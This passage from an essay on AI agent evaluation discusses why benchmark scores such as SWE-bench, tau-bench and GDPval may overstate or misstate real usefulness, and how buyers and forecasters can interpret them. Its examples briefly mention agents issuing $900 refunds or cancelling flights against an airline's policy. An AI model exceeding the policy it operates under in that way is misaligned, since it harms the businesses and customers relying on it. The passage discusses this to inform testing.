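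Maintainers have to maintain the code afterwards, so they may reject a working fix because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing fixes failed to repair the bug. An agent that could respond to the maintainer's comments might get many of these fixes accepted. But a company that used the SWE-bench score to estimate how much finished code an agent would produce could overestimate the amount by about a factor of two.

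Research tasks show a similar split. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be unusually critical of work on their own topic. The study is more useful as an example of agents completing the technical steps of a project without producing a result that an expert accepts.

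### From a simulated shop to a real one

Moving from a benchmark to a product changes many things besides the task. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) asks for an explicit argument that a result from one setup still applies to another. The argument should state which parts of the setups match, which have changed, and what changes would require a new test. Palia, Gully and Brooks draw on their experience at Microsoft and don't measure how often results transfer.

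A shop might want to use an agent with a high τ-bench retail score. The agent may have followed the benchmark's policy well, but the shop has different rules and perhaps a tool for issuing store credit that the benchmark didn't include. Real customers may also try to get refunds on other people's orders.

The change can also make an agent safer. If the shop's software blocks any refund above $100 without a manager's approval, an agent that gives away $900 refunds in the benchmark can't do so in the shop. Palia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the model's tendency and the effect of the product's safeguards separately, so that the shop would know to test the agent again if it removed the limit.

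### The case for narrow tests

A narrow test is cheap enough to run often. Four runs of the telecom tasks with GPT-4.1 would cost about $66, a tiny fraction of the cost of having experts compare one model's GDPval products. A developer who changes an agent's prompt every day can afford to rerun the telecom tasks each time, but not the expert comparison. The narrow test also starts from the same database each time, so it is easier to tell whether the change helped.

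A narrow test makes it easier to find out why a score fell. A developer can give the agent the right documents or remove the simulated customer, and see whether the score recovers. If an expert prefers another consultant's report to the agent's, the reason might be the facts, the argument or the layout, and no single rerun will show which.

Low scores on a narrow test can also be more informative than high ones. If an agent repeatedly cancels flights against the airline's policy, and the tasks and harness are sound, the airline has a good reason not to deploy it, however good its reports are. A high score only removes that reason for rejecting the agent.

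Much useful automation is narrow. Epoch can delegate its basic charts without an agent that can do a researcher's whole job. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness, mainly in helping people with individual tasks. On this view, a narrow test misleads only people who expect it to predict performance on other kinds of work.

### The case that they mislead

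Many people expect more from the scores, partly because of how developers and leaderboards present them. A buyer who sees two models tied at the top of an index will probably choose the cheaper one, and could get considerably worse reports if their work resembles Epoch's. Reading more leaderboards may not help if they all omit the same things, such as clients who change their minds or unwritten rules.

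One remedy is for the buyer to try the leading agents on its own recent work. Even a small trial can identify an agent that is clearly unsuitable. If 15 of 20 outputs are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate runs from 53% to 89%. The agent can therefore often do the work, but the interval is too wide to choose between two agents with similar success rates. The buyer should also record how long people spent checking and correcting the outputs, because an agent that saves three hours of writing but needs four hours of checking isn't worth using.

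Forecasters have a harder problem because they can't run a trial on future models. Hong and colleagues give several reasons benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they tend to test work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Forecasters who extend a rising benchmark score to 100% may therefore predict automation too early.

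Models can improve while their pass rate stays at zero. No model passed any of Epoch's tasks in October or November, but the best average score rose from 65% to 82%. The average doesn't reliably show how far models are from passing, because they may meet the easy criteria first. Pass rates can also start to rise quickly after a period near zero, as they have on RLI.

Forecasters also need to say what would count as automation. Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on the three deliverable benchmarks wouldn't show that AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, much as programmers have begun to do. Current deliverable tests can't measure how well that arrangement works, because they don't include a person who delegates the work, notices mistakes and asks for another draft.
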